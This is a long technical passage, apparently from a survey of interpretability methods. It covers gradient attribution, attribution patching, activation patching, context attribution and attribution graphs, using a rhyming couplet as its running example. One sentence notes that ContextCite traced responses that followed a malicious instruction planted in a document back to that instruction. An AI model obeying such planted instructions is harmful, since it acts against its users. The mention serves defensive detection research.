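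Integrated gradients averages the slope over a whole path instead of taking it at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_s = (x_s-x'_s)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_s}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

These scores sum to exactly $F(x)-F(x')$ over all positions. In practice, a sum over several points approximates the integral, and each point requires its own forward and backward pass.

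Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the shares in every layer should still add up to the output. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form that needs only one backward pass,

$$R(x) = x\odot\widetilde{\nabla}_x F ,$$

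where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\widetilde\nabla$ is a gradient with altered rules. Typical rules treat the scale factor in a normalisation layer as a constant and an activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. When two quantities multiply each other, each gets half the relevance.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts this to attention. The relevance of each product $A_{ij}v_j$ goes half to the value and half to the attention weight. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the attention scores $z_{ij} = q_i\cdot k_j$:

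$$R(z_{ij}) = z_{ij}\Big(R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij}\sum_k R(A_{ik})\Big).$$

### Where the slope misleads

If only one key changes, its attention weight $A$ is a sigmoid function of its own score, with derivative $A(1-A)$. At a weight of 0.99, which is close to the maximum of 1, the derivative is $0.99\times0.01 = 0.0099$, so small changes in the score barely change the weight.

Suppose that an attention head at "starving" puts a weight of 0.99 on the line break, and that patching in the key from the corrupted run would lower the score there by 8. The weight would fall to 0.03, a change of −0.958. The first-order estimate of this change is $-8\times0.0099$, or −0.079, which is 12 times too small. If a weight of 1 on the line break adds 5 to the logit for "rabbit", the patch would lower that logit by 4.8, perhaps enough to make another word the top prediction, but the estimated drop is only 0.4.

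This failure, known as saturation, affects the gradient through the attention pattern but not the gradient through the value vector, which contains the factor 0.99 instead of 0.0099. The estimate for a saturated head can therefore be reasonable for what the head reads and very poor for where it reads from. AttnLRP doesn't fix this, because its softmax rule multiplies the score by the ordinary gradient of the softmax, which still contains the factor 0.0099.

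Integrated gradients does much better here. Averaging the slope at four evenly spaced points along the path from the clean score to the corrupted one gives −0.964.

Pramanik and colleagues argue that integrated gradients can fail too. Their example is $f(x)=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-2)$ at $(0,0)$, where the gradient is zero even though raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. From a baseline of $(-1,-1)$, the gradient is zero along the whole path, so both inputs get a score of zero. But $f$ is also zero at both ends of that path, so there is no change in output to attribute. The example is better read as a warning that the choice of baseline determines which change in output the method attributes to the inputs.

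Gradient estimates can also fail when effects partly cancel. A state may raise the target's probability by one route and lower it by another, as when a later layer compensates for an earlier one. Suppose the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. A small estimate is correct when the two effects really do cancel, and patching then gives a small total too. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, Kramár and colleagues found three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so opposing direct and indirect effects can't explain its underestimate.

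### Repairs and their agreement with patching

Kramár and colleagues combine two repairs in a method they call AtP\*. For queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax exactly and applies the linear approximation only to the rest of the network. When a patch changes a query at position $i$, the estimate becomes

$$\sum_k \big(A'_{ik}-A_{ik}\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{ik}},$$

where $A'$ are the weights that the patched query really produces. Patched keys get the same treatment, summed over the queries that read them. In the example of the saturated head, this recovers the full change of −0.958 in the weight. For all queries and keys together it costs less than two extra forward passes.

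The other repair, GradDrop, addresses cancellation by running the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. If the whole indirect effect in the example above ran through one layer of a 26-layer model, blocking that layer would leave an estimate of 5.0, and the average would rise from 0.05 to about 0.25. That is still half the true effect, but it is more likely to make a shortlist.

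Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching as a way to shortlist sites. They ranked sites in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, then patched them in ranked order and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. Their prompts included pairs such as "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and "City: Beijing, Country: China". Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried apart from its own variants, and one variant, AtP\*, found important sites that the plain version had ranked far too low. They present no evidence on how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones. They are also unsure that the method works for whole layers or residual streams, where a patch makes a larger change.

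*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) did measure the agreement in size. Its method, relevance patching, keeps the difference between the two states but replaces the gradient with LRP's modified one. The experiment used 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to name who receives an object ("Mary" when John gives Mary a drink). The two names are swapped between the prompts in each pair. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and those from true activation patching in four of the eight models.

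| Model | Residual stream: attribution / relevance patching | MLP outputs: attribution / relevance patching | Attention outputs: attribution / relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.57 |

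In Gemma 2 2B, ordinary attribution patching is accurate for the outputs of single layers but poor for the residual stream. This is a problem for studying the line break, because researchers would want to patch the whole state at that position. Jafari and colleagues cite Nanda's explanation that residual-stream activations are large and that normalisation makes the response to changing them nonlinear. Relevance patching treats the normalisation factor as fixed, which probably accounts for part of its improvement over attribution patching. It used no special rule for attention in these experiments. In Qwen2 7B, the largest model, its best correlation was only 0.62.

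Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine the error itself. Writing $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ with respect to the patched state, they split it into

$$F(h+\delta)-F(h)-\delta\cdot\nabla F \;=\; \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta \;+\; \text{remainder}.$$

The quadratic term depends on how every later layer responds to the patch. Zhang and Wang found this network-wide curvature to be 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature at the patched component, and almost uncorrelated with it ($r=0.04$). A correction using only the local curvature gave errors above 750%. They instead add the full quadratic term, which they compute by differentiating the gradient once more. For large patches, they split the change into $K$ steps and correct each one, which makes the bound on the remaining error shrink as $1/K^2$. Five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama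 3.1 8B.

For the saturated head, the true value is −0.958 and the first-order estimate is −0.079. Adding the quadratic term improves the estimate to −0.39, and using four steps gives −0.995. Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, the size of the quadratic term divided by that of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, and for this head the score is 3.9.

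Both the reliability score and the correction require a separate second-derivative calculation for each site, which takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. Patching one site exactly takes only a single forward pass, so the analysis seems more useful for explaining why attribution patching fails than for saving computation.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the computation for exact patches instead. They found that on any one prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a representative sample of components, takes the median error and adds it to every unmeasured estimate. It uses the remaining computation to patch the components with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the mean absolute error by 17 to 26% compared with using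 the same running time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The correction mainly improves the sizes of the estimates, because adding the same number to all the unmeasured ones can't change their order.

The errors also recur across prompts. For attention heads on a factual completion task, a correction learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in the average effects by 75 to 79%, without any exact patches on the new prompts. This method suits a fixed task with many similar prompts better than a single couplet.

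We can't assume from these results that attribution patching will work in a new model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) used it on the residual streams of two robot-control models. Its correlation with activation patching was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$.

### Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution

Pramanik and colleagues also use second derivatives, but to score input tokens. Their method, Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA), gives token $i$ the score

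$$M_i\,\big(\beta\, S_i + \gamma\, D_i\big), \qquad \beta=\gamma=\tfrac12 .$$

$M_i$ is an attention rollout to the target position, weighted by the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, which HETA estimates by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of plus and minus ones. $D_i$ is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after masking the token. All three are non-negative, so HETA can't distinguish a token that makes the target more likely from one that makes it less likely. Because $D_i$ comes from an intervention, HETA is only partly a gradient method.

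HETA was tested on Qwen2.5 3B, GPT-J 6B, Phi-3 Medium 14B and Llama 3.1 70B, using three public datasets. LongRA puts distracting sentences between related words, TellMeWhy contains questions about why characters in stories act as they do, and WikiBio is a set of biographies. Soft-NC, one of two faithfulness measures, perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and records how much the output distribution shifts. On GPT-J, HETA's Soft-NC scores were 10.3, 9.2 and 3.8 on the three datasets, while the best competing method on each scored 2.05, 1.89 and 1.91. On Soft-NS, the other measure, HETA scored 2.31, 2.04 and 2.20, and no competing method scored above 0.83.

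A fourth dataset, which contains the irrelevant stories, has 2,000 items. GPT-4o and GPT-5 labeled the tokens needed to answer each question, and the evaluation tests whether HETA's highest scores fall on those tokens. Agreement with the labels shows that the scores pick out what a reader would consider relevant, which may differ from what the model used.

In a direct intervention test on 2,000 examples, Pramanik and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked tokens' contributions to the target position with those from a reference run, then compared the ranking with the resulting drop in the correct token's log-probability. On GPT-J, the rank correlation was 0.78 for HETA, 0.53 for HETA without the rollout factor and 0.41 for plain token gradients. On Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.75 for HETA and 0.40 for gradients. Puzzlingly, a ranking from causal tracing, which itself uses interventions, reached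 only 0.62 on GPT-J, and the paper doesn't make clear how those interventions differ from the ones in the test.

Some of the other numbers also have problems. In the ablation study, HETA's average Soft-NC on GPT-J "across all datasets" is 9.78, but the mean of the three scores above is 7.8. The stated running time for 1,000 examples on one A100 GPU is 455 seconds, whether the inputs have 512 tokens or 1,024. Masking 512 tokens one at a time in 1,000 examples would take GPT-J around 5,000 seconds at that GPU's peak speed, even if it reused the states at earlier positions. Either the masking is much coarser than described, or the stated time excludes it. A faster version with approximate second derivatives and overlapping windows took 245 seconds at 1,024 tokens, and one of the faithfulness measures fell only from 0.61 to 0.58.

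### Applying attribution patching to the couplet

A researcher could use attribution patching to look for a plan by pairing the carrot poem with one whose first line calls for a different rhyme, keeping the second line the same in both. They could then use one backward pass from "rabbit" to rank the states in every layer at the line break and at each later word, and patch the highest-ranked states first.

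A low estimate at the line break wouldn't rule out a plan there, because a saturated head at "starving" could cause the estimate to miss most of the plan's effect. Kramár and colleagues suggest checking for such omissions by patching random subsets of the sites outside the shortlist and calculating an upper confidence bound on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

Studying backward planning requires different gradient targets. The gradient of "rabbit" holds the words before it fixed, so measuring an effect on "like" requires a separate backward pass, starting from the log-probability of "like" at the position before it. This gives only the rate of change in that log-probability. Finding out whether a change at the line break would make the model write a different word, and how the line would then continue, requires making the change and letting the model generate the rest.

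## Measuring influence by replacing tokens and patching activations

Attention and gradient scores estimate what would happen if something in the model changed. An intervention makes the change and measures the result, so researchers use interventions to check these scores, which take less compute. The choice of intervention matters a lot, because two ways of testing the same position can give opposite results and both be correct.

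### Removing and replacing tokens

The simplest interventions change the text. A researcher could delete "carrot" from the couplet's first line, or replace it with another noun, and compare the log-probability of "rabbit" before and after. Scoring a response of any length takes one forward pass, because its words are already known, so testing $n$ tokens one at a time takes $n + 1$ passes, including one for the original text. Deletion shifts every later token by one place and can leave an ungrammatical sentence, so part of the measured effect may come from these side effects. Replacement avoids them, but the result then depends on the new word, which is why Jin and colleagues averaged over two replacements.

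Repetition is a harder problem. If two sentences in a document both contain the answer to a question, removing either one changes little. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sentences at once instead. They split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and draw random vectors $v$ of zeros and ones, where $v_i = 0$ means that source $i$ is missing. Each source has an even chance of staying. For each draw, they record the probability $f(v)$ that the model gives to its original response, and then fit a linear model to the log-odds:

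$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \;\approx\; b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i .$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. The weights are fitted with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the $|w_i|$ and so sets most weights to zero. LASSO suits this problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of draws needed. For a response about the weather in Antarctica with 98 sentences of context, 32 draws were enough, whereas ordinary regression would need at least 99 to determine its coefficients. Two sentences were responsible for the response, and removing both had roughly the sum of their separate effects.

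To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in the response's log-probability. They also tested whether sums of scores predicted the effects of new random removals. On summarisation and question answering with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini, ContextCite with 32 draws matched or beat average attention, gradients, text similarity and removing sentences one at a time. Average attention came close to ContextCite for Llama 3 but did poorly for Phi-3. When the response had followed a malicious instruction in a document, that instruction received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

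All of those passes are for one response, and the next response needs a new fit. AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in April 2025, learns from removals once and then relies on attention weights. For each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, let $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ be the total weight on the tokens of source $s_i$, averaged over the tokens of the response. The score is

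$$w_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i),$$

with one learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ per head. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging attention over heads. For each of 2,000 examples, the procedure hides a random half of the source tokens 32 times and records the log-odds of the response. It then adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as strongly as possible with those log-odds.

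Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even if the attention weights must be recomputed. Compared with running 32 passes per response, training saves compute overall after about 2,000 responses.

The tests used 400 examples from each of several datasets. Some tests measured which parts of a document influenced a summary or an answer (Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 mini), and others measured which of a reasoning model's intermediate thoughts influenced its final response (a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model). AT2 did about as well as separate ContextCite-style fits that used many removals, and consistently better than gradients or average attention. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned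 from the task itself. In a question-answering test, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the answers more than keeping passages chosen with 32 removals per question.

AT2 has no term for interactions between sources. It also can't identify which tokens favoured the word the model wrote. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads will probably attend to tokens relevant to both. More importantly for the couplet, every method so far treats a token as present or absent. Hiding the line break would remove both any plan stored there and the information that a line had ended.

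### Patching internal states

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three forward passes:

1. Run the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal states.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one state with the saved one from the clean run.

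If the third run produces "Paris", the restored state was enough to bring the answer back. To put the effect on a common scale, let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean result completely. For example, if the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. The first two runs serve for every patch, and each state then needs one more. Testing the residual stream after each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers at every position of a 20-token prompt takes 522 passes, which is the cost that Nanda's attribution patching avoids.

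A researcher can also patch corrupted states into the clean run to see which of them make the answer wrong. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream at a position, before testing single layers, heads or neurons.

Much of the early work with this method studied how models recall facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Eiffel Tower") and then restores hidden states from the uncorrupted run to see which ones bring back "Paris". The effects were concentrated in the early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and they concluded that the model looks up the fact there. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of real prompts instead of noise. The clear peak around layer 16 was no longer salient, and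 across variants of the test the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. In another task, noise made an attention head that normally helps the model answer correctly appear to hurt its performance. However, they don't conclude that the original result was an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks the real prompts gave sharper peaks than noise did.

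### Cutting edges and isolating paths

Patching a state at the line break shows that something there matters, but not which later positions read it. Attention knockout tests one such connection. To stop position $i$ from reading position $j$, it sets the attention score $q_i \cdot k_j$ to minus infinity before the softmax, so that $A_{ij}$ becomes zero. This takes one forward pass for any set of connections. Since the remaining weights must still add up to 1, each of them grows to

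$$A'_{ik} = \frac{A_{ik}}{1-A_{ij}} .$$

If a head at "starving" has a weight of 0.8 on the line break, cutting that edge multiplies its other weights by five, so a change in the output may come from the extra attention to other tokens. "Starving" can also receive information from the line break through the words in between. Blocking those routes too requires cutting the edges from every later position to the line break. AT2 hides a token during training by cutting these edges in all layers and heads.

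Path patching changes the information that travels along a route instead of cutting the route. Ma and Rui use a two-stage version to test the route from a source position through an attention head to a target position and on to the output. In the first stage, they run the clean prompt with only the source's state replaced by the corrupted one, and save each candidate head's output at the target. In the second, they run the clean prompt again, replacing only those heads' outputs with the saved ones. Any change in the result must have passed through the chosen heads, but it may have reached them indirectly. In the first stage, the altered state can also affect positions in between, or earlier heads at the target, and the chosen heads may read from those. Ruling this out requires holding those positions and earlier heads fixed too.

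| Method | What changes | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or replacing tokens singly | One input token | 1, plus 1 per token |
| ContextCite | A random half of the context | 32 to 256 per response |
| AT2 | Nothing, once trained | About 64,000 once, then the time of less than half a pass per response |
| Activation patching, causal tracing | One internal state | 2, plus 1 per state |
| Attention knockout | What one position reads from another | 1, plus 1 per set of edges |
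| Path patching | One route from a given source | 3, plus 1 per route |

These counts assume that the words to be scored are fixed. Tests of backward planning take more compute because the model has to generate new lines. Ma and Rui generated 100 lines for every layer and position they tested in the largest models.

### When either position is enough

Suppose the rhyme sound is available at two positions, such as the end of "grab it" (A) and the line break (B), and later positions can read from either. Let $Y(a,b)$ be 1 if the model writes "rabbit" and 0 otherwise, where $a$ and $b$ are the states of A and B, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. If either clean position is enough, $Y(1,1) = Y(1,0) = Y(0,1) = 1$ and $Y(0,0) = 0$. If the model needs both, only $Y(1,1)$ is 1.

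| | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either position is enough | 1 → 1, no effect | 0 → 1, full effect |
| Both positions are needed | 1 → 0, full effect | 0 → 0, no effect |

The same holds for B. In the first case, a researcher who only corrupts states would conclude that neither position holds the rhyme, while one who only restores them would conclude that both do. The answer to where the information is depends on the method, because corrupting a state tests whether the model can do without it, while restoring a state tests whether it is enough when everything else is corrupted.

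ContextCite's random removals give a third answer. A linear fit to $Y$ over all four combinations gives A and B a weight of ½ each in both cases. It finds both positions whichever way they combine, but the weights are identical for redundancy and joint necessity. (Only the constant differs, at +¼ when either is enough and −¼ when both are needed.)

*How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an imaginary model in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the probability of "Prize". Corrupting states identifies both words, the head, and the neuron, but restoring them one at a time identifies only the neuron, because its restored state already contains the result of everything before it. Restoring just the head leaves "Peace" corrupted. A restored state can therefore seem sufficient on its own when it actually depends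 on earlier components, and it is easy to make this mistake about a late layer at the line break.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the two effects differ by exactly the interaction between the patched component and everything that bypasses it:

$$\text{effect of corrupting} = \text{effect of restoring} + \underbrace{Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

The interaction is −1 when either position is enough and +1 when both are needed. They measured it in GPT-2 small on the task of naming who receives an object, for which earlier researchers had mapped a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads, called "name movers", copy the right name to the output. The name mover with the largest effect when restored (2.58) had an effect of only 0.29 when corrupted, an interaction of −2.28, and fell from first place to twelfth. Nine heads that detect the repeated name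 showed the opposite pattern, with all nine ranking among the top 26 when corrupted but only one when restored.

### States the model would never produce

Patching can create a state that no text could produce. Zeros and dataset averages are obvious examples, so *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) favours states from another real input. Even those can create unnatural mixtures. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example where natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that this kind of patching produces such states for nearly every shape of distribution, and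 they also measured departures from the natural distribution for three common methods.

Leaving the distribution does no harm if the next computation ignores the difference. If a weight matrix $W$ maps a change $v$ to zero, then $W(h+v) = Wh$. The danger is a hidden pathway that gives the expected answer by a mechanism the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how patching one direction of an MLP's activations can do this. Let $v_1$ be a direction that differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, so $W_{\text{out}}v_1 = 0$. Let $v_2$ be a direction that would affect the output but never varies in practice. If the difference between the two prompts along $v_1$ is $\Delta$, patching along $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ changes the MLP's output by

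$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\, W_{\text{out}} v_2 .$$

The patch works, though the model uses neither direction for the task.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen tested how often this happens. They first planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, so they knew which patches succeeded through those pathways. Measuring how far a patched state was from the nearest natural states was useless for spotting these cases, and often worse than chance. A better test is to rerun the patched model while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears.

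Liu and Chen then applied the test to the unmodified models, on tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "The keys near the cabinet". When they patched a whole residual stream, at either the subject or the final token, none of the successful patches depended substantially on neurons outside their normal range. For the other standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes did. Searches that optimise a direction until it produces the desired answer are more suspect. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that drove neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of an ordinary search's successes on one task ran through those pathways. When they barred the search from the most natural directions in the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the "is"/"are" task seemed to depend on out-of-range neurons.

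This is fairly reassuring about patching whole states, but less so about influence across positions. The test detected 80 to 94% of cases where planted pathways drove single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of cases where every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. We might expect unusual combinations when the line break comes from one poem and its first line from another. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention or at any other position. Some experiments also go much further from natural states than a patch does. Grant and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiply feature values by up to 15.

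### Later components that compensate

*How to use and interpret activation patching* quotes an estimate that the compensation McGrath and colleagues observed made up for about 70% of the loss. The remaining 30% is usually still visible, so this self-repair rarely hides an important component completely. The components that compensate are harder to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one. The eight known backup heads ranked above the others only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to 94% when heads were ranked by how much their effect grew after the three main name movers were removed.

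Removing all the heads at once does not solve the problem. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the score of the right name, relative to the wrong one, by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise this relative score when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is corrupted. Heads labelled "backup" also differ in how they behave. One had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 without the name movers, but three others had almost the same effect with or without them.

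"Backup" suggests a component that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation is there all along. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. They set this signal to different strengths $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the opposite verdict), and measured how much other, later components supported the correct verdict at each strength. A component that switches on after damage would show a flat response and then a rise. Of 81 later components, 68 instead followed a sloping line,

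$$E(\lambda) = \text{own contribution} + \gamma\lambda .$$

Lines fitted to the results at three strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91). $\gamma$ was negative for 52 of the components. These components counteract the main signal in the intact model and stop doing so when that signal is removed.

If that is right, the small effect of a patch reflects what the component contributes in normal use. A component that adds 1 to the output while counterweights subtract 0.7 in response contributes 0.3. Its direct effect is still 1, so the researcher has to decide which of the two effects to measure. The 52 counterweights came from components selected for their connection to words like "true" and "false", so counterweights may make up quite a different share of all components.

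*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) similarly found that heads in Pythia-410M that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so as the experiment removed ten heads that retrieve information from the context. Other heads contributed more, but not when only the direct path from the removed heads to them was cut. Path patching along that direct path would therefore have missed the compensation.

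If patching the line break fails to disrupt the couplet's rhyme, that is weak evidence against a plan, because self-repair might let later words still get the rhyme from "grab it". Patching both positions together would test this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 520 layer-and-position states in the earlier example form 134,940 pairs.

### The prompt pair and the metric

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the states that carry information about the landmark, and pairing it with an Italian translation finds those that carry information about the language. Neither pairing finds the states that lead the model to name a place, since those are the same in both prompts. Similarly, patching between two poems that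 differ only in their rhyme would not show how the model determines that it should rhyme.

The choice of prompt pair also affects how well the two directions of patching agree. For prompts that differ in one singular or plural noun, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between ranking GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of corrupting them and by the effect of restoring them. On the name task, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. They prove a bound on the interaction that gets smaller as the patched component and its surroundings change less, so pairs of similar prompts are safer in this respect. But similar prompts can hide part of the mechanism. Swapping the names leaves one name repeated, and none of the four "induction" heads, which help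 detect the repetition, then ranks in the top 26 when heads are corrupted. With unrelated names, one induction head ranks second.

The choice of metric matters because a probability cannot fall below zero. If the corrupted run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.01, restoring a harmful head can lower that probability by at most 0.01, but can lower the logit difference by any amount. When Zhang and Nanda used real prompts as the corruption, they found one of the two known harmful heads using probability and both using the logit difference. They recommend the logit difference, which suits a choice between two names. It suits poems less well because many words may rhyme, and a patch can lower the logit of "rabbit" relative to one alternative while the model writes a third word. Ma and Rui avoid this problem by counting how often the generated line ends in any word from the other rhyme family.

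### One layer or the whole position

"Patching the line break" can mean replacing its residual stream after one layer, replacing what one layer adds, or replacing its states in every layer. Replacing the residual stream after layer $\ell$ overwrites everything that earlier layers wrote there. If $\ell$ is early, attention in the layers above it can still bring the original rhyme back to the line break from the poem's unchanged first line. If $\ell$ is late, later words may already have read the original states in layers up to $\ell$. A position could therefore supply the rhyme even though no single-layer patch there changes it. Replacing the states in every layer avoids both problems and takes one pass per position, but it doesn't show which layer matters.

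Replacing only what one layer or head adds is a much weaker intervention, because the rest of the residual stream keeps its original content. On factual recall, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together gave a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of restoring each one separately. Heads can also have a larger effect together. At the line break in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found no measurable effect from any single head, but path patching five of them together often changed the rhyme.

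## Tracing features across positions with attribution graphs

The residual stream at the line break may encode the rhyme sound, the topic, the end of the line and perhaps a candidate for the next rhyme word. If patching it changes the rhyme, any of these could be responsible. Single neurons are smaller units, but one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Attribution graphs instead use features as their units and estimate how much each feature directly increases the activation of others at the same or later positions.

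### Splitting a state into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a state $h$ as a long list of feature activations $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from the list:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The function $f$ sets weak activations to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the state. Training penalises the error in rebuilding $h$ and the amount of feature activity. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

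An SAE describes what a state contains, but not how the next MLP transforms it. A transcoder has the same form, except that it takes in the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so its features replace part of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature is computed at one layer but can add to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer:

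$$\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\tilde h^{\ell}) \approx \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, z^{\ell'} .$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten attribution graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features, while cross-layer transcoders reduced that chain to features in layer 1. But if the original model does strengthen "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" in turn over several layers, the shorter graph is misleading because it omits those steps.

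### From a replacement model to a graph

Substituting the features for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement with the largest dictionary had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. This match rate is too low to use the replacement model directly to study the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the difference between each MLP's true output and the reconstruction as a fixed error term. It also freezes the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation layers at their values on that prompt. These changes make the outputs match exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

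Freezing makes everything between two features linear. Let the source feature $s$ have activation $a_s$ and decoder vectors $d_s^{\ell}$, and let the target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ have encoder vector $u_t$. The edge between them is

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} u_t^{\top} J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell} .$$

$J_\ell$ is the sum over all paths from the source's position to the target's that go through attention heads and residual streams but not through another MLP. A step through a head multiplies the vector by $A_{ij}W_OW_V$, and a step along the residual stream leaves it unchanged. One backward pass from a target, with gradients blocked at the MLPs and the frozen parts, gives all the edges into that target. The incoming edges from features, token embeddings and error terms sum to the target's input before $f$ is applied, apart from a constant.

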